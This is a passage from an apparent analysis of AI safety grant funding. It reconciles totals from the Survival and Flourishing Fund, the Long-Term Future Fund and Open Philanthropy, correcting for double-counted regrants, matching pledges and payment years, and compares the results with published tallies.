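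The 2026 row is a forecast. It includes $9.2 million of ordinary grants left over from the 2025 round and $5.7 million of matching payments, the midpoint between what recipients are known to have earned and the full value of the pledges. It also includes about $33 million from the 2026 Main Round, or 60% of that round's ordinary grants. The remaining $22 million or so is expected to go out in 2027, along with any matching payments from that round. The row leaves out the three theme rounds, which had no published results as of mid-November.

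The LTFF's 2026 row covers grants up to the closure in August. It leaves out the final $3.7 million, most of which will also appear in other organizations' records.

### Money that other funders also record

Some overlaps would affect a total for the whole field but not the two-fund series. In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) listed $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, $90,000 for Manifund, a platform that lets individual grantmakers give money away, and two grants of $522,000 and $700,000 for Longview Philanthropy. These grants total $1.84 million, or 4.5% of SFF's money for the year.

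These grants should stay in the series, since none of the money went through the LTFF. A field-wide estimate that also lists grants made by ARM Fund, Manifund or Longview should subtract SFF's grants to those organizations from SFF's total. The overlap is at most $1.84 million, because each grant was for general support and some of the money may have paid for salaries. ARM Fund is the clearest case of overlap, because it exists to make grants.

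SFF's "receiving charity" column does not reliably identify regrants. Manifund's receiving charity, Manifold for Charity, also received $1,241,000 in 2023 for the prediction market Manifold Markets, so removing every grant to that charity would wrongly exclude that money.

#### Open Philanthropy and the LTFF

The largest overlap is between the LTFF and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which provided 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022. If the same share applies to the $9.1 million the LTFF granted that year, about $4.1 million came from Open Philanthropy, and other donors added only about $5 million to the field.

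In August 2023, EA Funds announced that Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grant with a matching offer. For six months, Open Philanthropy would give $2 for every $1 donated to the LTFF, up to $3.5 million. Donors had filled the match by 21 December, so they had given at least $1.75 million. Together, the match and donations brought in at least $5.25 million, almost exactly what the LTFF paid out from May 2023 to March 2024.

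Adding the LTFF's spending to Open Philanthropy's would double-count up to $3.5 million, half of the LTFF's estimated payments for 2023. The fund may have spent some of that money in early 2024, so the correction should perhaps be split between the two years.

SFF's grant of late 2023 probably did not count toward the match, because Open Philanthropy excluded funders who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field, and Tallinn gave well over that. The $1.75 million therefore came mainly from smaller donors, whose gifts are unlikely to appear in any other fund's records.

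Open Philanthropy had also paid EA Funds' running costs, about $700,000 a year for all four of its funds. The LTFF's grant totals don't include this money, so deducting everything Open Philanthropy gave to EA Funds would remove too much.

#### The LTFF's last transfers and the 2026 round

A field total for 2026 would count about $2.9 million twice if it listed the LTFF's closing balance, the Transformative AI Fund's grants and the Lightcone Commons round: the seed grant of $0.9 million and the $2 million planned for Lightcone Commons. The easiest solution is to count the money where the final grants appear, and to list under the LTFF only the grants its managers make directly.

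The 2026 Main Round creates a similar risk on a larger scale. Moskovitz provided $29.0 million of it, and he and his wife, Cari Tuna, are also the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. If Coefficient Giving or the couple's foundation includes the SFF grants in its totals, adding those totals to SFF's would count up to $29.0 million twice, which is more than all SFF grants to the LTFF combined. SFF's table lists Moskovitz as the source but does not show whether the money came from him directly or through a foundation. An estimator should compare individual recipients in the two records before adding the totals.

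### What the corrections change in published tallies

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* is the most useful published tally because it has figures for both funds. For 2024 it lists $13.2 million from SFF and $4 million from the LTFF, a total of $17.2 million. The series above gives $33 million, nearly twice as much.

Almost all of the difference comes from the flexHEGs round and the Initiative Committee, which the tally leaves out. Adding them, with 76% of the committee's money counted as AI, raises SFF's part to $29.9 million. The LTFF's part hardly changes, at $3.7 million instead of $4 million. Moving payments between years also makes little difference, because the late rounds of 2023 and 2024 were similar in size.

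For 2023, the same tally has $30 million from SFF and $4.3 million from the LTFF, compared with about $26.5 million and $5.3 million in the series. The series takes its 71% AI share for SFF from the tally's $30 million, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The SFF figures differ because of payment dates and the grant to the LTFF. For the LTFF, the series uses both a higher total and a higher AI share.

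*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) covers only SFF and counts about $29 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025 as AI funding. It accurately calls this money "allocated", but the figure needs two changes before it can go into a table of yearly spending.

Nearly all the organizations with large matching pledges, such as MIRI, PIBBSS, Palisade Research, FAR AI and GovAI, work on AI, so any money that recipients failed to claim would come almost entirely out of the AI total. That total would fall from $29.4 million to about $25.5 million if recipients claimed half of the roughly $8 million in unconfirmed pledges, and to about $21.5 million if they claimed none.

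The other change is to count money in the year recipients received it. Probably only about $16 million of the 2025 round, for all causes, had reached recipients by the end of that year. Applying the tally's 86% share gives about $14 million for AI safety. The rest of SFF's money for AI that year came from grants it had announced in 2024, which a tally of the 2025 round does not include.

No published tally for 2025 or 2026 appears to combine the two funds. The better figure for 2025 is $24 million in a table of spending by calendar year, or about $32 million in a table of what funders decided to give. The second figure would need a note that more than a quarter of SFF's part depended on other donors. Mixing the two methods would be worse than using either one, because a table that takes 2024 from payments and 2025 from recommendations would leave out the $9.6 million that SFF announced in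 2024 and paid in 2025.
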